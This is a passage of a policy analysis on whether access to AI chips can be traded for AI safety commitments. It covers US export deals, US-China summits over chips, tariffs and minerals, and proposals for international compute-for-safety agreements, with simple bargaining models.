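| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Larger chip quotas | Secure data centres and model weights; reporting | Diversion, with a limited AI safety element | Refusal of licences | Never enforced; formally rescinded |
| UAE, May 2025 and July 2026 | Chips without a licence for listed buyers; defence goods | Matching investment; export controls | Commercial and diversion | Loss of listed status | In force; two firms' approval ends in April 2027 |
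| Malaysia, October 2025 | Tariff relief | Alignment with American export controls | Diversion | Higher tariffs | Signed; main tariff basis struck down |
| Saudi Arabia, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain | Security and reporting | Mainly diversion, as far as published | Licence conditions | Approved |
| Draft rule, March 2026 | Very large chip orders | Security commitments and matching investment by governments | Commercial and diversion | Refusal of licences | Not adopted |
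| Licence rule, November 2026 | Licences, with an exemption for American companies | Effective export controls; checks on customers | Diversion | Refusal of licences; import restrictions; blacklisting | In force; open to comment until 19 January 2027 |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | None specified | Cooperation on supply chains | Supply-chain security | None specified | Signed by ten countries |

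Only the Diffusion Rule contained a clear AI safety commitment, which was about guarding model weights. The published terms of the other arrangements contain no promise to test models for dangerous abilities, limit their training or report accidents. The Saudi approval and any private licence conditions could include safety terms that the public hasn't seen. Secret terms would still be a poor example for other countries, which could not copy them or check whether anyone complied.

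### What importers gained

The UAE did best, gaining licence-free chips for its government and its leading AI company, along with easier access to defence technology. Part of this 2026 reward was relief from chip controls that the United States had imposed on the Gulf states only in 2023. Most Emirati companies still have worse access to chips than they did before the controls.

The comparison is less favourable for the five countries in the November rule. Before the rule, most of their buyers could import chips without a licence, because BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. The countries must now show good export controls to regain that access. In bargaining terms, the United States lowered their disagreement point and then offered to raise it again. This may be justified if Chinese companies were using the chips to evade controls, but it does not make the importers better off than they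 were before the rule.

Both cases favour American companies. Eight of the ten businesses on the original Emirati list are American, and in the five newly controlled countries an American-owned data centre can get chips without a licence while a local competitor has to apply for one. Local developers might still rent the computing power they need, but a foreign firm would then keep the profits and decide whether to cut off a customer.

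The importers have alternatives that may strengthen their position, though some are better than others. Several of these governments have stayed on good terms with China. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* notes that Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil belong to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026. Membership does not give them comparable chips, however. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, met Chinese leaders days after his country signed the San Francisco Declaration and spoke of practical cooperation on AI in health care and manufacturing.

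Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands are in a different position because they make equipment or components that American chip companies cannot easily replace. Carnegie warned in 2025 that strict controls on allies might lead Japan and the Netherlands to stop cooperating on restrictions against China. None of the three was among the five countries that BIS added in November.

### What a promise of access is worth

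An importer that changes its laws in return for chips must consider how long the access will last. In less than two years, BIS published worldwide quotas, declined to enforce them, drafted a new worldwide system that it did not adopt, promoted the UAE and then restricted five countries. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026, and BIS released its new licence requirement for Singapore the next day. The declaration had not promised chips, so the United States broke no commitment, but other governments could reasonably conclude that joining Pax Silica does not protect a member's chip supply.

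Early reports of the November rule also mentioned Norway and South Africa. BIS left them out, but the Commerce Secretary can designate more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as a sign of disagreement within the government. A foreign buyer therefore cannot be sure that a friendly contact at the Commerce Department will make the final decision.

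Importers may now face new restrictions on chips they have already installed. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an operator may need new authorisation if it starts renting these chips to restricted customers. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future supplies. BIS also claims that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023, although it had earlier advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power as a service.

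This gives the exporter a way to influence chips after delivery, which could help it enforce a safety agreement. It also makes the chips less valuable to the importer. Suppose access is worth 2 units a year, starting now, and the importer values each year's benefit at 90% of the previous year's. Permanent access is worth

2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20.

If there is a one in four chance each year that a new rule will end the access for good, its value falls to

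2 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.75) ≈ 6.2.

An importer would spend 10 units on a testing laboratory and trained inspectors for permanent access to chips, but not for uncertain access. It might still agree to invest in American data centres, because it could keep or sell them if the chips stopped coming. When the rules are unstable, an importer is therefore more likely to offer concessions it can recover and less likely to make lasting changes to its laws.

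## AI safety, tariffs and chips in US-China talks

China has more leverage over the United States than most chip importers do, because American factories depend on minerals that China controls. In 2025 and 2026 the two governments exchanged concessions on minerals, tariffs and export controls. They also discussed AI safety, often at the same meetings and through the same officials, but none of the terms they announced made a safety commitment depend on chips or tariffs.

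### Rare earths and the truce of October 2025

In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, three minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. According to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), analysts widely saw the ban as retaliation for the Biden administration's new restrictions on chip technology. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and 36% of its mined antimony, according to American government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs, China also imposed export controls on seven rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets.

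That same month the United States stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier American controls. It reversed the decision in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had included the reversal in a trade deal over magnets. His remark is good evidence that the United States used chips as a bargaining concession, but it wanted rare earths in return.

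In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and in October China announced broad controls on rare earths. Both governments shelved these measures after Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October.

The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025) describes the terms of the truce. The United States cut its average tariff on Chinese goods from 57% to 47% in return for more Chinese help against fentanyl. China paused its latest rare-earth controls for a year and promised to buy more American farm goods. The United States paused the expansion of its export blacklist.

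The truce was a package deal, but much of what each side offered was to withdraw its own recent threats. AsiaOne's *Trump-Xi 'amazing' summit brings tactical truce, not major reset* reports that the truce broadly returned relations to where they were before the tariffs of April 2025. It therefore produced large gains compared with a continuing trade war, but few compared with the start of 2025.

Trump said he had discussed chip sales but not Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, according to The Independent's *Trade takeaways from Trump's meeting with Chinese leader Xi*. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said only that the leaders had not specifically discussed Blackwell chips. Xi proposed that the countries work together on AI, among other subjects such as telecom fraud and infectious diseases, but did not publicly ask for concessions in return for cooperation on AI.

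### Chip sales for a share of the revenue

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China, including sales of Nvidia's H20, in return for export licences. Chinese regulators questioned whether the H20 contained hidden controls and discouraged companies from buying it. In December Trump offered to allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a 25% share.

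The Commerce Department published the conditions for exporting the H200 to China in January 2026. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China. The exporter must show that the sales will not cause shortages for American customers, and China may receive no more than half the volume sold in the United States. Buyers must have security procedures and check who uses the chips remotely. The government collects its 25% through a tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing.

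These are commercial terms and anti-diversion conditions. The laboratory tests the chip's performance, not the AI models a buyer will train on it.

Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese buyers, each for up to 75,000 chips. If each chip cost $30,000, a full order of 750,000 would bring the US government about $5.6 billion. If the government came to expect this income, a later threat to stop sales over safety would be more expensive to carry out.

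Nvidia had delivered none of the chips by late May. In July an American trade official said "very few" had been shipped to mainland China and Hong Kong, and Chinese customs were still blocking the chips in September, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still spoke of a "paucity of orders".

Trump said that China had chosen not to buy H200 chips because it wanted to develop its own. According to the Fudan analysis, this confuses cause and effect, because the American conditions made the purchase unattractive. China feared that someone could tamper with the chips during testing, and it did not want to pay Washington for the right to build its own computing infrastructure. But according to the same analysis, China also has strategic reasons to avoid foreign chips, and Chinese products already made up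 more than 41% of its AI accelerator shipments in 2025. China may have been holding out for better terms, or it may have wanted few H200s on any terms. Either way, the licences gave the United States little to exchange for safety standards.

### Beijing, May 2026

American and Chinese officials held one formal dialogue on AI risks before 2026, in Geneva in May 2024. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) recalls that the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought diplomats who wanted an end to export controls. Singer writes that a "chips for safety" deal was rejected in 2024 and should be rejected again. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden nevertheless agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States tightened its chip controls a few weeks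 later, so China made this commitment without getting easier access to chips.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's Foreign Ministry said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. Bessent said the dialogue would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals. The Chinese announcement did not state this aim, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* in the newsletter aisafetychina. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington had suggested a wider agenda, calling for a "race to the top" on safety.

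American statements about chips were inconsistent. On 14 May Greer said that export controls were "not a major topic of discussion". The next day Trump first said that the H200 "didn't come up", then that it "did come up" and that "something could happen on that". Stan later reported that Greer had denied any discussion of chip controls, which is a stronger denial than the Greer quote in the Fudan analysis. The leaders probably discussed chips at least briefly, but these statements do not show whether anyone linked chips to AI safety.

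The report about the ten approved buyers appeared during the summit, so the licences and the AI dialogue became public in the same week. That timing suggests a possible link, although the Commerce Department had set the licence conditions in January, four months before the dialogue.

The governments' accounts also differed in emphasis. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a relationship built on "fairness and reciprocity" and lists deals for American workers, farmers and industry. Liu (2026) writes in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine. The Heritage Foundation (2026) reports that the fact sheet also raised concerns about rare earths, and notes that neither side had announced new tariffs or export controls.

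China may have wanted that silence more than anything else. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) describes Beijing as trying to forestall new tariffs and controls. If China was offering cooperation in return for American restraint, Washington would keep its side of the deal by not issuing new rules, and outsiders would have difficulty detecting the exchange.

### Washington, September 2026

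American and Chinese officials discussed AI shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The same round of talks covered tariff cuts and an extension of the truce. Bessent led the American side on trade and also pressed for a channel for the governments to warn each other about AI incidents.

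After the summit, both governments announced the channel and another AI dialogue by November. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which events the two sides would report or what a warning would contain. Without a duty to report specified events, each side can send a warning through the channel but has no promise of receiving one.

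The trade results were somewhat more concrete. According to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the governments extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027, and continued work on a plan to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's goods. The White House said that China would buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028. A new Board of Trade, which the leaders had agreed in May to create, began work on the tariff cuts.

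The two published accounts overlapped on the AI channel but differed elsewhere:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Xinhua still wrote "AI" in November |
| Rare earths | Shipments should return to "appropriate levels" | No promise of larger shipments reported |
| Taiwan | Not mentioned | Xi asked Trump to oppose Taiwan's independence |

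The last difference comes from Știrile ProTV's *Ce au convenit Trump și Xi și ce au evitat să discute*, which also reports that Beijing had hoped for a much longer truce and that there was no sign of looser controls on advanced chips. The public accounts do not identify any concession that China made or received in exchange for the AI channel.

American officials also limited what the dialogue could lead to. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump said the United States would not slow down and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). These statements leave room for warnings about accidents but make shared testing or limits on training less likely.

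### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The American licence rule on rented computing power took effect that day. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI and not to let AI act autonomously in major military operations. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", according to Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*.

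Bessent's version does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had proposed working together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi's phrase covers both civilian and military AI but does not describe an agreed military rule. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A commander who approves a computer's list of 200 targets in two minutes might satisfy Bessent's wording while exercising little control.

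According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump did not mention chips in his opening remarks, and neither did China's account of the meeting. The White House had not yet published its account. Trump told Fox News that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones existed, but he did not mention safety tests as a condition.

The leaders did not finish the tariff deal, which Trump called "30-for-30", either. The first reports on it included no date for the cuts to begin. American officials wanted China to buy more farm goods, while China wanted lower tariffs on its consumer goods first. Even this exchange of similar concessions had taken more than six months.

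### Minerals and deadlines after Shenzhen

On 24 November China extended its suspension of the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January 2027. Exporters still need licences, and China still bans exports to American military users. China had separately extended its pause on the October 2025 rare-earth controls to 10 January, the day the truce expires.

China did this despite having threatened countermeasures over the new American rule. Its Commerce Ministry had said that the rule violated understandings between the two leaders, The Straits Times reports. That statement is the best public evidence of an unwritten bargain involving chips. But the ministry's threat concerned trade measures, with minerals the obvious means of retaliation, and it did not threaten to leave the AI talks.

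The day after the extension, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity, and China reserved the right to respond. Meanwhile, the countries' first working group on farm trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the next AI dialogue was still pending on 17 November.

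Trump and Xi were due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The tariff cuts and the future of the truce were left for that meeting, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

### Package, parallel talks or separation

The public record is consistent with three interpretations of these summits. The governments may have made a tacit package deal, in which China cooperates on AI safety as long as the United States relaxes chip controls or tariffs. They may have held parallel talks, discussing these subjects at the same meetings without making one depend on another. Or at least one government may have deliberately kept chips and safety separate. The table lists evidence that would help distinguish these interpretations.

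| Evidence | Tacit package | Parallel talks | Deliberate separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of the negotiations | A safety promise offered on condition of chips or tariff cuts | No such offer | An offer that the other side refused to discuss, or an agreement not to make one |
| Instructions to negotiators | Permission to trade one subject for the other | Separate goals for each subject | A ban on trading them |
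| After new chip controls | China reduces cooperation on AI safety | AI talks continue | AI talks continue under a prior understanding |
| If the truce expires | The AI channel closes too | The channel may survive | The governments have arranged for it to survive |

The evidence from 2026 best fits the reading that the talks ran in parallel. China kept AI cooperation in its account of Shenzhen even though the new chip rule had just taken effect. It also blocked the chips that would have been the most obvious reward for a safety promise. The tacit linkage reading could still be right if China's reward was the delay of harsher controls. Trump had put off tougher chip limits before the summit, saying you should not "insult China just before you get there". But he was protecting the whole visit, and tariffs, farm sales and minerals also depended on it.

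The US and China kept AI safety separate from trade more deliberately in 2024 than in 2026. Choosing to discuss safety within a trade mechanism suggests that a government is not determined to keep the two apart, although Bessent said that human control of military decisions had "nothing to do with competition" over AI. The Fudan analysis also calls chips the most "readily verifiable test" of both countries' sincerity in the AI dialogue. This is a Chinese academic view, not government policy, but it suggests that Beijing could link safety and trade later.

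A breakdown in January would not by itself show whether China had linked the AI talks to other issues. China might suspend the talks because it had always regarded them as part of a package, or because it was angry and wanted another way to retaliate. Earlier drafts containing a conditional promise could support the first explanation. Without such drafts, the best clue would be whether China restored the talks in return for relief on chips or when relations improved.

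Each side may also have had little reason to ask for concessions in return, because both benefit from some safety measures directly. Suppose a warning channel uses 1 unit of each government's resources and saves each of them 3 by preventing an AI accident from looking like an attack. Each gains 2 without any concession on another issue. Measures against terrorist use of AI may benefit both sides in a similar way. A government would be more tempted to demand concessions if a safety promise slowed one country's developers more than the other's.

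### Drezner's doubts about linkage between rivals

The political scientist Daniel Drezner's work on sanctions gives a reason to expect little from tactical linkage between adversaries such as the US and China. *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) argues that governments most readily use economic pressure against adversaries, who are the least likely to concede much because they expect more disputes and worry that giving in now will make them look weak or leave them worse placed in the next one. Although Drezner was writing about sanctions, a demand that China change its AI rules or lose access to chips has the same structure.

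Suppose China would gain 3 units of value from the chips and lose 1 by accepting the safety tests. It would accept if this were the only negotiation. But if accepting encouraged the United States to make five more demands, each with a loss of 0.5 for China, the total loss would be 3.5 and China would refuse. Drezner made a related point in *The Trouble with Carrots*, arguing that a government that expects conflict hesitates to offer its rival rewards that the rival could use against it. American officials who oppose chip sales to China reason similarly.

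The best reply is the 2025 truce, which linked several issues between two governments that expected many more disputes. Each could restore its tariffs or controls if the other cheated, and neither had to give up a lasting advantage. Drezner himself later found that sanctions often succeed as threats, before anyone imposes them.

This reply is stronger for tariffs and minerals than for chips, because the United States can raise a tariff again in January but cannot easily recover 75,000 chips from a Chinese data centre. Safety standards are less one-sided, because China would also benefit from learning that one of its models was dangerous. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incident reports and methods of testing models, but says that China would not accept compliance rules "defined unilaterally by the US".

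### When both sides can hurt each other

In the earlier threat example, the exporter got the larger share of a 10-unit deal because the importer would lose 4 units from a chip cut-off and the exporter only 1. If the importer can also withhold minerals, and the exporter would lose 4 units from that and the importer 1, then each side loses 5 units if the talks fail. Each side again gets 5 units from the deal, so China's minerals cancel the advantage that the United States gets from chips.

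They also make failure more expensive. With both threats, the two countries together lose 10 units instead of nothing. If talks have a 20% chance of failing through a misunderstanding, the expected total falls from 8 units to 6:

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6.

Both sides could gain by giving up their threats together, as they roughly did in the truce, but each would lose by doing so alone. The truce's short extensions let each government check whether the other has kept its promises before renewing its own, but they also create frequent deadlines at which the truce could collapse.

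Mutual threats leave less leverage for AI safety. If the United States uses a pause in chip controls to obtain rare earths, it cannot also demand a testing law from China in exchange for the same pause. In July, Bessent was still pressing China to "fully meet its commitments" on rare earths and farm goods, according to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026). A new demand for safety tests would have had to compete with those outstanding commitments.

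New mines and refineries elsewhere would weaken China's threat, and better Chinese chips would weaken the American one. Both governments therefore have a reason to use their leverage early, even if waiting would let them negotiate a more careful agreement on AI.

### Promises from divided governments

A concession is worth less if the person offering it cannot deliver it. In November Bessent publicly complained that Lutnick's Commerce Department had been slow to restrict certain Nvidia chips. A week after the department issued its new rule, Trump helped restore Jensen Huang, a prominent opponent of strict chip controls, as head of Nvidia. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that Chinese officials "don't really know who they can talk to" and that the scandal had probably reduced the chance of AI safety talks.

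Congress and the courts add to the uncertainty. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November and will take control in January, about when the truce expires. They have signalled that they will press for stricter controls on advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. A bill called the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Trump halved one tariff in the 2025 truce, and the Supreme Court later struck it down along with others.

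Suppose the United States offers chips worth 10 units to China in return for a testing law that China would pass only for a benefit of at least 6. The president, the Commerce Department and Congress each have an independent 20% chance of stopping the deliveries. The chance that all three allow the deliveries is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so the offer is worth only about 5 units to China. China would refuse a deal it would have accepted from a united government.

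Domestic division can help a negotiator refuse a demand, but it does not help him make promises. Trump can plausibly tell Xi that Congress would never allow unrestricted chip sales. But he has also suggested that China might buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, and carrying that out would fall mostly to his successor, because his term ends in January 2029.

China's promises are not entirely dependable either. American officials said before Shenzhen that China had not yet bought all the farm goods it had promised. Large Chinese technology companies had approval to buy H200s, but Chinese customs stopped the chips at the border. An American negotiator who wanted safety tests from those companies could not assume that offering them chips would win over their government.

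## Proposals to exchange compute access for safety standards

The chip deals that governments had published by December 2026 did not require anyone to test AI models for dangerous abilities. Researchers have designed agreements that would require such tests and offer access to chips as part of the reward. Four of these designs differ mainly in how much a state has to promise and who checks that it keeps the promise.

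### Four designs

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes that a group of states make three commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems), share its benefits with states that would otherwise miss out, and keep dangerous systems away from non-members. Sharing the benefits would compensate poorer members for the cost of regulation, and export controls would stop outsiders from undercutting the regulation. O'Keefe expects the United States and its democratic allies to form the core of the group because they contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Most other states could join if they accepted all three commitments.

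Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, describes a Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Under it, a state could import large quantities of the best chips only if it complied with the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. Belfield would introduce the agreement in four phases. The first three (a chip registry, audits of suppliers, and security features on the chips) mostly help to prevent diversion. Chip imports depend on safety rules only in the fourth phase, so governments that stopped after the third would have better export controls but no safety standards.

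*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying states instead of companies. An international organisation would check whether a state had adopted minimum standards and could enforce them. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states chips. Aviation already works similarly. The United States can bar a country's airlines if the country does not meet international safety standards.

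Members might have to apply these bans to keep their own certificates. An exporter that kept selling chips to an uncertified state would then risk losing access to other members' markets. This would help when rival exporters each want someone else to refuse the sale.

The strictest design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a ban on new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of the computation the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Members could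 still buy chips and run existing models under supervision.

| | Chips for Peace | Secure Chips Agreement | State certification | Superintelligence ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Regulate frontier AI, share benefits and control exports | Meet the agency's safeguards and track chips | Adopt and enforce minimum standards for civilian AI | Stop large training runs and research towards superintelligence |
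| Reward | Chips, software and help from richer members | Large imports of the best chips | Access to members' markets, and possibly to their chips | Chips and existing models, under supervision |
| Penalty | Expulsion and loss of chips and software | Loss of chip imports until the state complies | Loss of AI exports, and possibly of chip imports | Loss of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military attack |
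| Inspector | International experts, other members and the intelligence services of powerful states | The agency, eventually with visits to data centres | International auditors for the state; its own regulator for companies | An international technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors |
| Non-members | Controls on chips, cloud computing and high-risk models | No large chip imports | No AI exports to members, and possibly no chip imports | Presumed refusal of chips, and the same risk of attack |

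All four designs use participation linkage, but states would value the reward differently. A country that wants chips to run hospital software would give up little by joining the superintelligence ban. A country that wants to train a leading model would get chips it could not use for that purpose, so its reason for joining would have to be the safety that the ban provides. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will for such an agreement.

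The proposals also differ in how they treat governments' own AI projects. Trager and colleagues leave out military AI because they expect civilian rules to be easier to agree on. A state could then avoid the standards by moving a dangerous project from a company to its military. O'Keefe's plan covers frontier AI more generally, but he concedes that states may find it harder to regulate themselves than to regulate their companies. The superintelligence ban would also apply to military data centres, with less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites.

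### When the payment adds to the danger

Unlike lowering tariffs on beef, offering chips in exchange for a safety promise might make AI more dangerous, because the importer could use them to train the models that worry the exporter.

Suppose a chip sale is worth 1 unit to the exporter before it considers the risks. The importer might then build dangerous models, and the expected harm to the exporter depends on the importer's safety standards:

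| Standards | Value of the sale | Expected harm | Net value to the exporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| Weakly verified | 1 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Well verified | 1 | 0.6 | +0.4 |

The importer may have signed the same text in the second and third rows. With weak verification, the standards reduce the harm slightly, but the exporter would still do better to keep its chips. If the standards either work fully or fail completely, and *p* is the probability that they work, the sale is worth

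1 − [0.6*p* + 1.4(1 − *p*)] = 0.8*p* − 0.4.

The exporter gains only if *p* is greater than one half. A negotiator who obtains a stricter testing law but no way to check it may therefore do worse than one who makes no deal.

The importer also has to keep its promise for long enough. Suppose the chips last four years, and the harm is 0.15 a year with tests and 0.35 a year without them. These add up to the 0.6 and 1.4 in the table. If the importer tests its models for one year and then stops, the total harm is

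0.15 + 3 × 0.35 = 1.2,

so the sale is again worth −0.2. The exporter breaks even if the tests last two years. In practice it might need them to last longer, because better algorithms would make the same chips more dangerous in their third and fourth years.

O'Keefe warns that a state could leave the agreement and keep the computing power and trained models it had received. Scher and colleagues worry more about chip factories. Most AI chips are useful for only a few years, but a state that built a chip industry while a member could keep making new ones after it withdrew. They would therefore approve chip sales between members by default but require the governing council to agree unanimously to any sale of manufacturing equipment. The council could also limit how many chips members produced each year so that none could stockpile them before leaving.

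A commercial payment could make a dangerous sale look attractive to the exporter. If the importer paid an extra 0.3 units, the sale with weak verification would be worth +0.1 to the exporter, although the expected harm would still be 1.2. Countries outside the deal may also suffer. If half of the 1.4 units of harm from a sale with no standards fell on them, the exporter would count only the other 0.7 and gain 0.3 from the sale. Those countries would therefore have good reason to want a say in the terms.

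### What inspectors and chips could verify

Inspectors can check a chip's location more easily than a model's safety. The table lists some of the methods in these proposals.

| Method | What it could establish | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of serial numbers | Who is responsible for each chip | Chips that never entered the registry |
| Timed signal to the chip | Roughly where the chip is | Who is using it and why |
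| Slow connections between chips | That the chips cannot easily train a large model together | Dangerous uses of an existing model |
| Repeating a declared computation | Whether the operator described it accurately | Computations on hidden chips |
| Testing the finished model | Some dangerous abilities | Abilities that the test does not cover |

Belfield thinks a basic registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors could then inspect a sample of the chips instead of every one. If a country had registered 100,000 chips and secretly sent 1,000 of them abroad, auditors who picked 300 serial numbers at random and asked to see those chips would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. This method works because the country must hide many chips to gain much. Sampling its AI models would give less assurance,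 since a single model could be dangerous and the auditors might not pick it.

The timed signal is a coded message that the chip has to answer. A chip moved to another continent takes longer to reply. Other features could make a chip stop working unless it regularly received a new permission code, which would let the exporter respond to a breach after delivery. This would also make the chip less valuable to the importer, whose hospitals and banks might come to depend on a foreign government's permission. China already suspected that Nvidia's H20 contained hidden controls. Requiring several governments, including the importer's, to approve a shutdown would give the importer more protection, but would also let it block the penalty for its own breach.

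These features are not ready to replace inspectors. Scher and colleagues, using estimates from 2024, expect features secure enough for use between rival states to take another two to five years to develop. Manufacturers would then have to put them into new chips or add them to old ones. Until then, the superintelligence ban would rely on inspectors at the data centres, cameras and measurements of power use. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

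Hidden data centres are also a problem. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could easily find a site with 100,000 advanced chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Some smuggling would therefore be tolerable under an agreement meant to stop only the largest training runs, though not under one meant to stop small but dangerous models.

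Some promises are also easier for inspectors to verify than others. A limit on training is relatively easy to verify, because training a large model requires many chips with fast connections between them, and inspectors can estimate how many operations the chips performed. A promise to test models properly is harder to verify. Inspectors might be able to confirm from records that the developer ran every test on the list, but not whether the list was adequate or whether the developer had trained the model to pass. Chip-based verification therefore suits the superintelligence ban better than it suits the other three designs, although importers would probably find testing much easier to accept than a ban.

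Trager and colleagues would leave most inspections of companies to national regulators. This would help protect trade secrets, a concern because states have reportedly used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology. But a regulator may be lenient with its country's leading developer. International auditors would therefore have to judge both whether the right laws exist and whether the regulator achieves results, as the Financial Action Task Force does for money laundering. An auditor could, for example, ask how many models the regulator had rejected or sent back for more tests in the past year. If there were none, the auditor would still have to find out whether the models were safe or the regulator was weak.

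### Whether to use the leverage now or later

Supporters of chip controls disagree about when to offer access. Some would maintain the controls first, because an importer short of chips may promise more than one with plenty, and early sales could help a rival catch up before it accepts any standards. Belfield argues that strengthening the existing controls preserves the option of using them to support a safety agreement later, since importers cannot usefully stockpile chips in the meantime.

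Others think this leverage is shrinking. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely chips are to spread and the supply chain to become less concentrated. They also cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two thirds each year. Their proposed ban would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside supervised sites. Those chips would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After two years of algorithmic progress at the estimated rate, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 81 days. This is why the ban also covers research into better algorithms.

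More efficient algorithms weaken some kinds of control more than others. Developers who want the best model can combine better algorithms with more chips, so they may value access to chips as much as before. But a developer who only wants to reach a fixed, dangerous level of ability needs fewer chips each year. An exporter could therefore keep its leverage over developers competing to build the best model while losing its ability to prevent a particular kind of harm.

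Recent evidence also weakens some assumptions behind the case for waiting. In September 2024 Belfield wrote that most assessments considered smuggling relatively small and expected China to need years, if not decades, to build its own supply chain. Since then, Chinese products have taken a large share of the country's AI chip shipments, China has blocked H200s that the United States was willing to sell, and the Megaspeed affair has renewed concern about smuggling.

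This evidence suggests that China would not make large concessions for H200s in 2026, but it does not show that Chinese chips are as good as American ones. A share of shipments does not measure the chips' computing power, and it partly reflects both governments' restrictions on American chips. The Megaspeed case does not show how many chips, if any, reached China.

A simple example shows why timing matters. Suppose being without the exporter's chips costs the importer 10 units now, and this loss shrinks by 2 units a year as local chips improve. Accepting safety standards would cost it 5 units. Tighter controls would raise the loss to 12 units, but they would also encourage investment in local chips, so the loss would shrink by 3 units a year. The importer's loss in each case would be:

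| Years from now | Current controls | Tighter controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 |
| 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |

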